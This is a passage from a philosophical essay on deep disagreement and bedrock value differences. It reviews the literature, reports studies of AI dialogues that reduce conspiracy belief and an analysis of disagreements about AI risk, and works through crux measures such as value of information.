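Turner and Wright agree that Lugg's picture fits some disputes, such as whether taxpayers should fund a new football stadium. They say it works there because the parties already share so much. When the parties share too little, something has to change their background understanding before argument can start, and Turner and Wright think it is misleading to call this process argument too.

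Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, asks how Lugg's methods, such as disentangling ideas, are supposed to work in detail. Suppose Jill says that people shouldn't be equal before the law because they aren't equal: some are clever and some are not. Jack tells her that she has confused equal rights with equal abilities. If she already knows the difference, or if he can derive it from something else she believes, he has persuaded her by argument, but from common ground. If nothing she believes supports the distinction, he can only put it to her and hope that she sees it, much as you might convince someone that it is raining by opening the blind. She may well see it, but he hasn't given her a reason to accept it.

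Melchior (2021), in *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement*, makes a similar point more generally. A rational listener won't accept a conclusion because of an argument unless she accepts enough of its premises. She may already believe a premise, or take it on trust from the speaker. If she does neither, the speaker needs another argument for it, and that argument has premises too. Unless the speaker can simply show her something, the chain of arguments has to end at a premise she already believes or will take on trust.

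This is a good argument for a weak version of Fogelin's first premise. People who argue need to start from something the listener accepts, but it may be very little, and the speaker doesn't have to accept it. *The Limits of Critical Thinking* (Levi 1992) gives an example from the abortion debate. A supporter of abortion rights can point out that if a fetus has a right to life, it doesn't lose that right because its mother was raped. She needn't believe it has such a right. An opponent of abortion who makes an exception for rape then has a problem, and only because he doesn't want to contradict himself.

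Davson-Galle also counts this as rational persuasion, and it shows that Fogelin asks for too much common ground. But the opponent can remove the contradiction either by deciding that the fetus has no right to life or by deciding that abortion is wrong even after rape. In the second case, a good argument has changed his mind and left the two people further apart.

In *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, Phillips (2008) claims that people need no shared beliefs about a topic to argue about it. They need enough language to understand each other, and they need to follow some rules of procedure, such as defending what they say when challenged, responding rationally to reasons, letting each other speak and being sincere. They must also be able to find the real source of their disagreement. Two people might argue forever about whether God exists if one means the creator of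 the universe and the other means a spirit that unifies it.

Phillips complains that Fogelin makes argument about abortion look hopeless by comparing it with an argument about groceries, where the parties hardly disagree. She also rejects his view that it is a waste of time to talk to a baseball fan who won't accept the record book. The fan may have found mistakes in other books from the same publisher or attended every game. Then he and his opponent disagree about how good the evidence is, which they can discuss.

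Phillips thinks people can discuss values too. Two contractors, for example, might disagree about a pack of wild dogs on a building site. One wants to have the dogs shot at once, and the other wants to wait for animal control. The first may believe that human life matters more than animal life, while the second may believe that the two are of equal worth and that nobody is in much danger. Phillips says evidence can support or refute all of these beliefs. That is clearly true of the belief about danger, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a dog's life is worth as much as a person's. Phillips herself says that nobody can verify or falsify answers to ethical questions.

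Phillips's better point is that an argument that seems to have failed may have had some effect. She compares changing a belief to pulling a tooth, which may need weeks of wiggling before it comes out. But people may not have that much time. In another of her examples, two doctors with very different views of medical ethics have minutes to make a decision, and working through their differences could take hours. Phillips rightly calls this a practical obstacle, but it still means the doctors won't settle their disagreement by argument that day.

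Davson-Galle takes a position between the optimists and Fogelin. He thinks that people can persuade each other with less common ground than Fogelin requires, but that argument cannot settle some disputes even when the parties share almost everything. Suppose Jack and Jill have the same moral theory, accept nearly all the same principles and both rely on moral intuition. Jack intuits that eating meat is wrong, and Jill intuits that it isn't. Neither bases this view on anything deeper.

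Jack and Jill's case is a problem for almost everyone's account of deep disagreement. Fogelin traced deep disagreements to whole systems of belief, but Jack and Jill differ over only one proposition. They could follow all of Phillips's rules and still disagree. Lugg could say that they may find an argument later, and perhaps they will, but he can't say that more common ground would help, because they already agree on nearly everything. The two friends seem to be in much the same position.

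Even so, Jack and Jill can't be sure that they have run out of arguments. Hitchcock thinks nobody ever can, and he has a personal reason to worry about people who think they can. When he heard Fogelin present his paper in 1983, he thought abortion was wrong, and Fogelin's account of souls entering embryos struck him as a caricature. Hitchcock believed in the same basic human rights as everyone else in the room and resented being treated as someone with whom argument was impossible.

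### AI dialogues and entrenched beliefs

Fogelin says that deep disagreements are immune to appeals to facts. Many psychologists have said something similar about conspiracy theories, arguing that people hold these beliefs to satisfy psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the counterevidence people usually get is not very good, or doesn't address their particular reasons for believing.

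In their experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and what they saw as evidence for it. An AI model summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using evidence that addressed their reasons. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

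The journal *Science* later published a notice about problems with the paper. Phelan explains for the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%.

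Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations work. They ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, one using GPT-4 and the other GPT-5.2, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
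| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. Among participants who called the theory very or extremely important to their worldview, belief still fell by 8 points in the versions that used evidence.

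The AI changed people's beliefs a lot by the standards of this research, but most still thought the theory was more likely true than not. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

Studies of other beliefs have found similar effects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations weakened belief in new conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. According to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), accurate information gave Republicans more confidence in American elections, and the change lasted.

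These results count against the view that people ignore evidence against their strongly held beliefs. They are less of a problem for Fogelin, who never said that intensity makes a disagreement deep. He had in mind people who agree on the facts and still disagree. The participants had offered evidence for their theories, and many became less confident when they saw better evidence on the other side. They seem to have accepted the kind of reason that the AI gave them. If so, Melchior wouldn't call their disagreement with the AI irresolvable, however long they had believed their theories.

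This is also why the results may not carry over to values. *Just the Facts* suggests that the AI succeeds because it knows far more relevant facts than any human debunker. The two friends already have the relevant facts, so that advantage would help little in their dispute. The 3.8 points don't show what an AI could achieve in a dispute about values either, because the AI in that version had to avoid reasoning as well as evidence. It couldn't use the sort of moral argument that Feldman and Phillips have in mind, and it was still trying to change a factual belief.

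In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues come closer to testing whether argument changes values, because these theories have been tied to prejudice against Jews for centuries. But someone could stop believing such a theory and keep the prejudice. None of these experiments tested values directly. A direct test would start with people who, like the two friends, agree about the facts of a case, and measure whether argument changes how much weight they give to a promise.

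## Do moral disputes rest on values or on facts?

The two friends agree about every relevant fact only because the example was set up that way. People in real moral disputes usually disagree about some of the facts too, so it is hard to tell whether their moral disagreement would remain if they agreed on the facts. Some philosophers and psychologists think moral disagreement would mostly disappear if people knew the facts, reasoned well and set aside their own interests. Others expect many disputes to end in a bedrock value difference, a difference in basic values that no evidence or argument acceptable to both parties would remove.

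### What would be left in ideal conditions?

Philosophers care about this mainly because of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are such truths, it would be odd for well-informed, clear-headed people to disagree about them forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Realists try to show that few moral disagreements are radical.

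They have several explanations for the rest. People may disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. They may resist a moral view because it would make their own behaviour wrong. Some disagreements may be only apparent, since two societies might accept the same underlying principle but differ over polygamy because it suits the conditions of only one of them. Derek Parfit added that people haven't been doing secular ethics for very long, so it is too early to read much into philosophers' continuing disagreement. Richard Boyd made perhaps the boldest prediction, that agreement on nonmoral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral ones.

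Smyth (2021) thinks ignorance of nonmoral facts will almost never explain the moral diversity that ought to worry realists. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, doubts there is much moral disagreement to explain.

Even if the realists are right, most moral disputes might not have a factual crux. David Brink, another realist, counts a lack of systematic reflection as one of the shortcomings that keep people from agreeing. Suppose two people would agree only after spending years working their moral beliefs into a coherent system. Their disagreement isn't radical, but they couldn't end it by looking up a fact.

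### The Hopi and the American South

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest, looking for moral differences from white Americans that no religious or other nonmoral belief could explain. Anthropologists had already described many societies with unfamiliar moral views, but they often gave little idea of how far those views came from such beliefs.

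Brandt's best-known example is about how Hopi children treated birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, the children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt tried hard to find a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that birds are rewarded in an afterlife for suffering, but the Hopi he spoke to believed neither. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude". Brandt thus treats it as evidence of a fundamental difference when two groups have the same beliefs about something but still judge it differently.

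Michele Moody-Adams replies that an outsider can't establish that the beliefs are the same. A practice gets its meaning from the culture around it, so Brandt couldn't be certain that the Hopi and white Americans were judging the same thing. Certainty would require a full description of what the practice meant to the people involved, and she doubts that anyone can provide one across cultures. Doris and his co-authors answer that this objection applies equally to both sides. If interviews can't show that two cultures have different values, they also can't show that the cultures share values and differ about the facts.

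That is a good answer to a realist who wants to use anthropology, but it doesn't help Brandt much. His conclusion still depends on his failure to find another explanation. The adults might also not have objected because they had never thought much about the birds.

In 2008 Doris and Alexandra Plakias used an example from within the United States, in which the two groups share a language and many beliefs. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had argued that white southerners inherited a culture of honour, in which a man has to answer an insult, violently if necessary. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. Herders could easily lose their animals to thieves and couldn't count on the state to punish theft, so they benefited from a reputation for retaliating.

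Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. In a laboratory study, a stranger bumped into some white male students and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners and about 35% in the insulted northerners, compared with about 40% in students from either region who were not insulted.

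Doris and Plakias think the realists' explanations fail here. Self-interest doesn't explain why an employer would excuse a stranger. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree that the man in the bar had insulted the applicant, and there is no evidence that southerners reason worse. Doris and Plakias would accept a difference as fundamental if it survived all such explanations, and they admit that they haven't tried every one.

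Doris and Plakias's argument is weakest in ruling out a disagreement about facts, because southerners might change their minds if they saw vividly how much violence the honour code causes. Doris and his co-authors reply that southerners might also decide that honour is worth the violence, and that the burden is on realists to show otherwise. Both are guesses about what southerners would say, and researchers could ask them. But the history slightly supports Doris and Plakias, since the attitudes remain even though the conditions that made retaliation useful have mostly gone. If southerners valued retaliation only as a way to deter thieves, the attitudes would probably have faded by now.

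Fraser and Hauser object that the data show only that northerners disapprove more strongly of this kind of violence, and that this isn't a real moral disagreement. That seems too strict, since two people who differ only in how strongly they object to something can still want different things done about it. Fraser and Hauser also point to what may be a better example, Abarbanell and Hauser's finding that rural Mayan people in Mexico judged harming someone no worse than letting the same harm happen. Urban Mayan people nearby, like Western internet users, thought causing the harm was substantially worse. A later study of ten societies found that in some, including both Western ones, people cared a lot about whether a wrongdoer had acted on purpose, while in others this made little or no difference.

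None of these studies shows what people would think after long reflection. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick draws on how people ordinarily acquire moral norms to argue that the realists' explanations may still apply to Doris's examples. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a distortion. Some think emotion gets in the way of moral judgment, while others think it can help people see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical may be premature until someone settles questions like this.

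### Different values or different victims?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about American politics. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, traces political disputes to differing values. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* lists five foundations of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, and the other three less strongly. If that is right, a conservative who thinks that burning a flag is disloyal may have no crux about harm, and showing him that nobody got hurt would not address his objection.

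Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that everyone judges actions by how harmful they seem, and in particular by whether someone seems to be hurting a vulnerable victim. In their view, liberals and conservatives disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. For example, liberals often talk about the dangers that undocumented immigrants face at the border, while conservatives often talk about drug cartels. People who see immigrants mainly as potential victims will want to protect them, and those who see them mainly as a threat will want to protect other people from them.

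*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies of this idea, with more than 6,000 participants in total according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Participants' assumptions about vulnerability predicted their moral judgments and charitable behaviour. These assumptions also usually explained the link between politics and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. Liberals tended to divide the world into very vulnerable groups and invulnerable ones, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread. When the researchers changed these assumptions experimentally, participants' moral evaluations changed too.

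An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, argues against moral foundations theory in more detail. In the theory's own data, scores for loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88, so the two can hardly be separate parts of the mind. The questionnaire also favours conservative examples. Its loyalty questions are mostly about patriotism, for instance, and its purity questions are about sex and religion. Liberals care more than conservatives about obeying an environmentalist authority and about the purity of nature.

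People also exaggerate how far apart liberals and conservatives are. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, a 2012 study, participants guessed how a typical conservative would answer questions about loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals overestimated conservatives' concern by 0.55 standard deviations on average, and conservatives themselves overestimated it by 0.34. People who judge the two sides by reputation will therefore expect more value differences than there are.

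The evidence so far seems to favour the view that moral disputes rest on facts, but this depends on whether assumptions about vulnerability are factual. Womick and colleagues say such an assumption is a belief about how the world is, not a moral belief. That is true of some of these assumptions. One can count how often people attack police officers or measure how quickly coral reefs are dying. But the researchers also asked about a four-week-old fetus, the Bible and the American flag, and their questions covered mistreatment and victimisation as well as harm. Asking whether someone can mistreat a flag is very close to asking whether it is wrong to burn one. As in Fogelin's abortion example, biology wouldn't settle whether a four-week-old fetus can be a victim.

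In the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, attributes the disagreement to these assumptions about vulnerability rather than to fundamentally different values. Her claim goes further than the studies can show. Some of the assumptions are factual and could be cruxes, but others already contain the value in dispute. The experiments show that changing an assumption can change the moral judgment, but they don't rule out the reverse. Someone who dislikes the police, for example, may be slower to see them as vulnerable.

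People can also share a concern about harm and still disagree about a lot. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, point out that a utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian won't use a person merely as a means however much harm it would prevent. Both care about harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies in which liberals' judgments about moral dilemmas were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives', but equally sensitive to moral norms. Similarly, asking the two friends who is vulnerable wouldn't reveal what they disagree about.

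### Counting disagreements about AI

The studies of vulnerability ask people about their views and then look for correlations. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead took apart the arguments that people gave. They first released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. It covers what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI in nearly 500 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. The method has four main steps:

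1. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately work from a summary of each guest's views. They list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated. A third model, GPT-4.1, compares the two lists and makes the final version.
2. The models label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value.
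3. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic from a different guest, and ask whether one person could hold both. If not, the two conclusions conflict.
4. For each conflicting pair, they find the premises that clash. A clash is a root if it wouldn't go away when another one was settled.

The table shows how the clashes divided on average. Each figure is a share of the roots, except the 33.4% for values in the last row, which is a share of all clashes.

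| Debate | Conflicting pairs | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 7,526 | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 869 | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 265 | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

Values were never the largest source of conflict. In the first two debates, they caused fewer clashes than one would expect from how often the guests relied on them. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

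In the debate about relationships, by contrast, all of the clashes between Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman were about values. Kuyda thinks AI companions can reduce loneliness. Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that time with an artificial partner is as good as time with a person. Values caused more clashes in this debate than their share of the premises would predict, but with only 65 conclusions on the two sides, the excess could be due to chance.

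Although value differences were never the largest source of disagreement, a single one can keep a dispute going after the parties have settled everything else. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. The models traced their remaining disagreement to two causal questions, including whether the gains will be widely shared, and two value questions, including whether the transition is worth the harm to social stability. Research could in principle settle both causal questions, but Altman and Dalio could still disagree about the value questions.

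The share of pairs with at least one value root would therefore be more useful, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of it. If values made up 11.1% of the roots in an average existential-risk pair, at least 11.1% of the pairs must have had a value root. Most pairs had only one or two roots. If values typically made up half the roots in the pairs that had a value root, the share would be about 22%.

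The obvious objection is that people often don't mention their values. Koçak and colleagues take this seriously, since by their own count speakers left 42.5% of value premises unstated, compared with fewer than 10% of factual ones. They reply that their method fills in missing premises by assuming that each speaker means to be coherent, so unstated values still enter the comparison. They also point to a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months discussing their disagreements. Its researchers also found that the experts differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect.

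The second reply is fairly strong for existential risk, but the first is less convincing. A model filling in a missing premise will probably supply a bland one that everyone accepts, such as "human extinction is bad". It is less likely to work out how much risk of extinction a speaker would accept in return for curing most diseases, because the argument may be coherent without that premise. Two people can agree on every value in the list and still weigh them differently.

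The human checks don't settle this either. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that language models had also written, and they didn't check how the models sorted the clashes. What podcast guests say about AI is also limited evidence about moral disputes in general. Nearly everyone is against extinction, so we shouldn't expect the same result from a study of abortion.

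### Do people really hold the principles they state?

When someone states a value, it may not be a good guide to what they would accept. Scott Alexander argued in a 2018 essay, *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, that people are much less principled than they sound. Some Americans say their country should only look after its own citizens, but support sending help to Japan after a tsunami. Others say foreigners matter just as much as Americans, but hardly any of them propose moving most of the budget for poor Americans' healthcare to clinics in Africa, where the money would go much further. Alexander thinks nearly everyone has both instincts, to different degrees.

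He also thinks that both parties' supporters changed their views on immigration within about a decade for political convenience. If he's right, their values weren't fixed. But that doesn't help much in finding a crux, because values that change for convenience, and not because of evidence or argument, may not depend on the answer to any question.

Alexander accepts that some value differences are real. He and a former girlfriend agreed about almost everything in politics and philosophy, but she thought it good to create extra happy people and he didn't. They debated this about a dozen times without getting closer to agreement. He concludes that people may have a few differences like this with almost anyone, including their closest friends, and that these differences don't neatly match political parties.

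*Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?* argues that he conceded too much. Before an American strike on Iran, one poll found only 23% of Republicans in favour of attacking. Another, which asked about attacking if Iran was trying to build a bomb, found only 27% opposed. The essay concludes that most Republicans were waiting to hear whether Iran was trying to build one, and that a nativist who supports disaster relief may similarly have a long list of conditions in mind. The polls illustrate a crux, though differently worded polls could also differ for other reasons. The essay later questions its conclusion, because if social pressure stops someone from ever checking their conditions again, their position is hard to distinguish from a value. A reader's comment on the essay cites Isaiah Berlin, who thought that a person's own good values often conflict. Someone can oppose both war and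 an Iranian bomb, and a list of conditions doesn't determine which should take priority.

In *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, Alexander later suggests that many values began as rules of thumb. Punishment deters people from hurting each other, so people came to feel angry at wrongdoers, then to think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and some now think so whether or not the suffering prevents any crime. On this account, people's values differ because they stop at different points in this progression, so their differences are real but understandable. He admits that the same account applies to caring about other people's happiness, and that the idea of fundamental value differences then begins to seem more plausible again.

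This account may explain where a value came from, but a crux depends on what would change someone's mind now. A study showing that harsh sentences don't deter crime could change the mind of someone who supports them for that reason, but not of someone who thinks murderers deserve to suffer regardless, even if deterrence is why people first came to feel that way. The same is true of southerners who value honour, whatever first led them to value it.

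### How often should we expect a bedrock difference?

The answer depends a lot on the dispute. Arguments about public policy nearly always involve open questions about what a policy would do, so most of them probably have a factual crux for at least one side. Many will also involve a difference in values. If the AI debates are any guide, that might be true of between a tenth and a quarter of disagreements on subjects like existential risk, and a third or more on subjects like companionship. These figures could be too high, because a good argument might resolve some of the value differences, or too low, because people leave so much unsaid. A bedrock difference is probably present in a minority of policy disputes, and very few disputes consist of nothing else.

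Moral dilemmas are different because the people who write them usually fix the facts on purpose, leaving readers little to argue about except how to weigh one principle against another. An AI debater that practised on dilemmas would probably run into fundamental differences in values much more often than one that practised on school uniforms. The rate should also rise during a single debate, because the more factual questions two people settle without resolving their dispute, the more likely their remaining disagreement is about values. Alexander and his girlfriend, for example, had already agreed about nearly everything else.

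## How is a crux measured, and when is its value zero?

Some questions are better cruxes than others. If two parents learned whether uniforms reduce bullying, both might reverse their views, or one might become slightly less sure. Forecasting researchers have two ways to measure how good a crux is. Value of information is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer. Gap reduction is how much closer two people can expect the answer to bring them. The two measures can differ because both people can learn something and still disagree as much as before.

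Both measures start from credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A parent with a credence of 0.76 that the school should require uniforms is 76% confident that it should. This is a slightly awkward way to describe a moral view. Someone who follows Stevenson could read the number as strength of support, but then a parent at 0.5 might have a settled but lukewarm attitude toward uniforms rather than being unsure.

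### Value of information

Researchers often measure uncertainty as entropy. If someone has credence x in a claim, the entropy in bits is:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

This is 1 bit when x is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when x is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when x is 0 or 1.

Call the verdict M (the school should require uniforms) and the question Q (do uniforms reduce bullying?). A parent has credence p in M and credence q that the answer to Q is yes. Her credence in M would become p₁ if she learned that the answer was yes, and p₀ if she learned that it was no. The value of information is:

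VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

The value of a crux to a person is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer. Dai and colleagues use this definition in CruxBench.

Suppose she is 80% confident that uniforms reduce bullying. Her credence in M would be 0.9 if she learned that they do and 0.2 if she learned that they don't. Her current credence in M is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76, which has an entropy of about 0.80 bits. Learning the answer would leave her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty if uniforms reduce bullying and 0.72 if they don't, for an expected 0.52. The question is therefore worth about 0.28 bits to her. No question could be worth more than 0.80 bits, since that is all the uncertainty she has about M.

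A particular answer can leave someone less certain than before, but the expected reduction in her uncertainty is never negative. It is zero only if her view of M would be the same whatever the answer, or if she is already certain of the answer. In the second case, the question can still be a crux in Sabien's sense. A swimmer who is certain that there are crocodiles in the lake would change her mind about swimming if she learned that there were none, but she doesn't expect to learn anything by checking.

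### Gap reduction

The simplest measure of gap reduction is the current distance between two people's credences in M minus the expected distance after they learn the answer to Q. But the two people may disagree about how likely each answer is, so we have to choose whose expectation to use.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has a measure called value of discrimination. It combines the two people's credences in Q by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one person thinks the odds are 4 to 1 in favour and the other thinks they are 4 to 1 against, the combined credence is 0.5. Call the combined credence c, and call the two people's credences in M a and b. Then:

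VOD = D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)]

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines D, the size of a disagreement, as what each person would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. D simplifies to the difference between the two credences multiplied by the difference between the base-10 logarithms of their odds. A crux's value is positive if the two people can expect to disagree less once it is resolved, and negative if they can expect to disagree more.

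The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example. Alice is 99% confident that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Bob is 1% confident. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not anyone builds AGI. Bob puts it at 60% if someone does and 0.4% if nobody does, which makes it 1% overall. D is about 1.28 now. It would be zero if someone built AGI and about 1.5 if nobody did. The combined credence in AGI is 50%, so the VOD is about 0.52. The question has no value to Alice, because neither answer would change her mind about catastrophe, but learning the answer would still, on average, narrow the gap between her and Bob.

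That narrowing depends on Alice and Bob disagreeing about AGI. A rational person's credence today equals the average of the credences she expects to have later, since otherwise she should change it now. So if two people give Q the same probability, the average difference between their future credences must equal the difference today. The gap may shrink on one answer and grow on the other, but they can't expect it to shrink overall. VOD is also never positive in this case. This formally supports Sabien's rule that a double crux must also be something the parties disagree about.

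### Three disputes

I use invented numbers to make disputes easier to compare. In the dispute about bullying, parent A, the parent described above, has a credence of 0.8 that uniforms reduce bullying, and parent B has a credence of 0.2. Both would have a credence of 0.9 in M if they learned that uniforms reduce bullying and 0.2 if they learned that uniforms don't, so A's current credence in M is 0.76 and B's is 0.34. Once they learn whether uniforms reduce bullying, they will have the same credence in M, whatever the answer is.

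Now suppose two other parents disagree about whether a school has the right to tell children what to wear. Both put the probability that uniforms save families money at 0.5. Parent A would be at 0.95 on M if uniforms save money and 0.65 if they don't. Parent B would be at 0.35 if they do and 0.05 if they don't. Both parents count saving money in favour of uniforms, so learning the answer would move them in the same direction by the same amount.

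The two friends who disagree about the promise, by contrast, have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 that the woman should break her word. Let Q be whether broken promises erode trust between friends. Learning the answer to Q would change neither friend's view, so its value is zero for both of them and it can't bring them closer.

| | Bullying | Cost of uniforms | The promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's credence in M | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
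| B's credence in M | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value of Q to A (bits) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Value of Q to B (bits) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Gap now | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Expected gap after the answer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| VOD | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0 |

The negative VOD in the dispute about cost comes from the institute's logarithmic scale, on which the difference between 0.95 and 0.35 is larger than the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, although both are 0.6. The institute chose this scale because many of its forecasters had very low credences, and it thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. That makes sense for the risk of a catastrophe, but less clearly for a verdict about school uniforms, where the plain difference is easier to interpret.

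The zeros in the last column depend on the choice of question. Suppose Q were instead "Does preventing serious harm outweigh keeping this promise?" If knowing the answer would make each friend certain about M, the question is worth 0.47 bits to each of them, which is all of their uncertainty, and answering it would close the gap completely. Restating the dispute therefore gives a perfect crux, as it would under Sabien's formal definition, so the formulas are useful only for questions that the parties have some agreed way of answering. For a bedrock value difference, every such question would have an expected gap reduction of zero or less.

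A double crux also moves a disagreement from M to Q. If two people would have the same view of M once they knew the answer to Q, they must disagree about Q at least as much as they disagree about M. The parents are 0.42 apart on uniforms and 0.6 apart on bullying. The move helps if they can study bullying, but it wouldn't help if Q were as hard to settle as M.

### When does shared evidence bring people together?

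Even if one question doesn't end a dispute, two rational people who keep sharing evidence might have to agree eventually. Two well-known theorems support versions of this idea for Bayesians, people who update their credences by the rules of probability.

As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem is that rational Bayesians must have identical credences if they started with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's current credences and rationality. A prior is a credence held before seeing the evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Suppose two doctors have the same priors but have seen different tests of the same patient. If one is less confident of the diagnosis, the other can infer that her colleague has seen evidence against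 it, and should become less confident too. Once both have taken all such inferences into account, their credences must be the same.

The same paper calls the assumption about priors problematic, and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest credences common knowledge. The assumption is even more doubtful in ethics. If the two friends started out giving different weights to promises, it is hard to see why one starting point would be the rational one. Assuming they had identical priors about such things comes close to assuming they have no basic difference in values.

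In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless series of observations. Their priors can differ, as long as neither person gives zero probability to any event that the other gives a positive probability. As the observations accumulate, their predictions about the rest of the series will almost certainly converge.

For example, two people might disagree about how often a bent coin lands heads. One acts as if she had already seen eight heads in ten flips, and the other as if he had seen two. They start with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that the next flip will be heads. After they watch 1,000 flips together, of which 700 are heads, their credences are about 0.701 and 0.695, so their starting points hardly matter.

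But the theorem is about predictions of what people will observe. If the parents watched enough schools, they would come to agree about how much bullying to expect with uniforms. The friends would come to agree about what usually happens after someone breaks a promise, but they would never observe that harm outweighs promises. If their views about M don't affect what they expect to see, their predictions can merge completely while their probabilities for M stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

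Certainty can also prevent agreement. Evidence changes a Bayesian's mind by multiplying her odds. If her credence in a claim is 0.001, evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false will raise her credence to about 0.5. If her credence is zero, her odds are zero, and they stay at zero however strong the evidence is. Henry, the neighbour who reads the Bible literally, could never learn that the Earth is old if he gave that possibility zero credence. Complete certainty is one way to represent a hinge commitment, since Pritchard thinks that people are as certain of their hinges as they can be. The fit is imperfect, because a flat-earther can gradually give up her conviction, which a Bayesian with a credence of 1 can't do.

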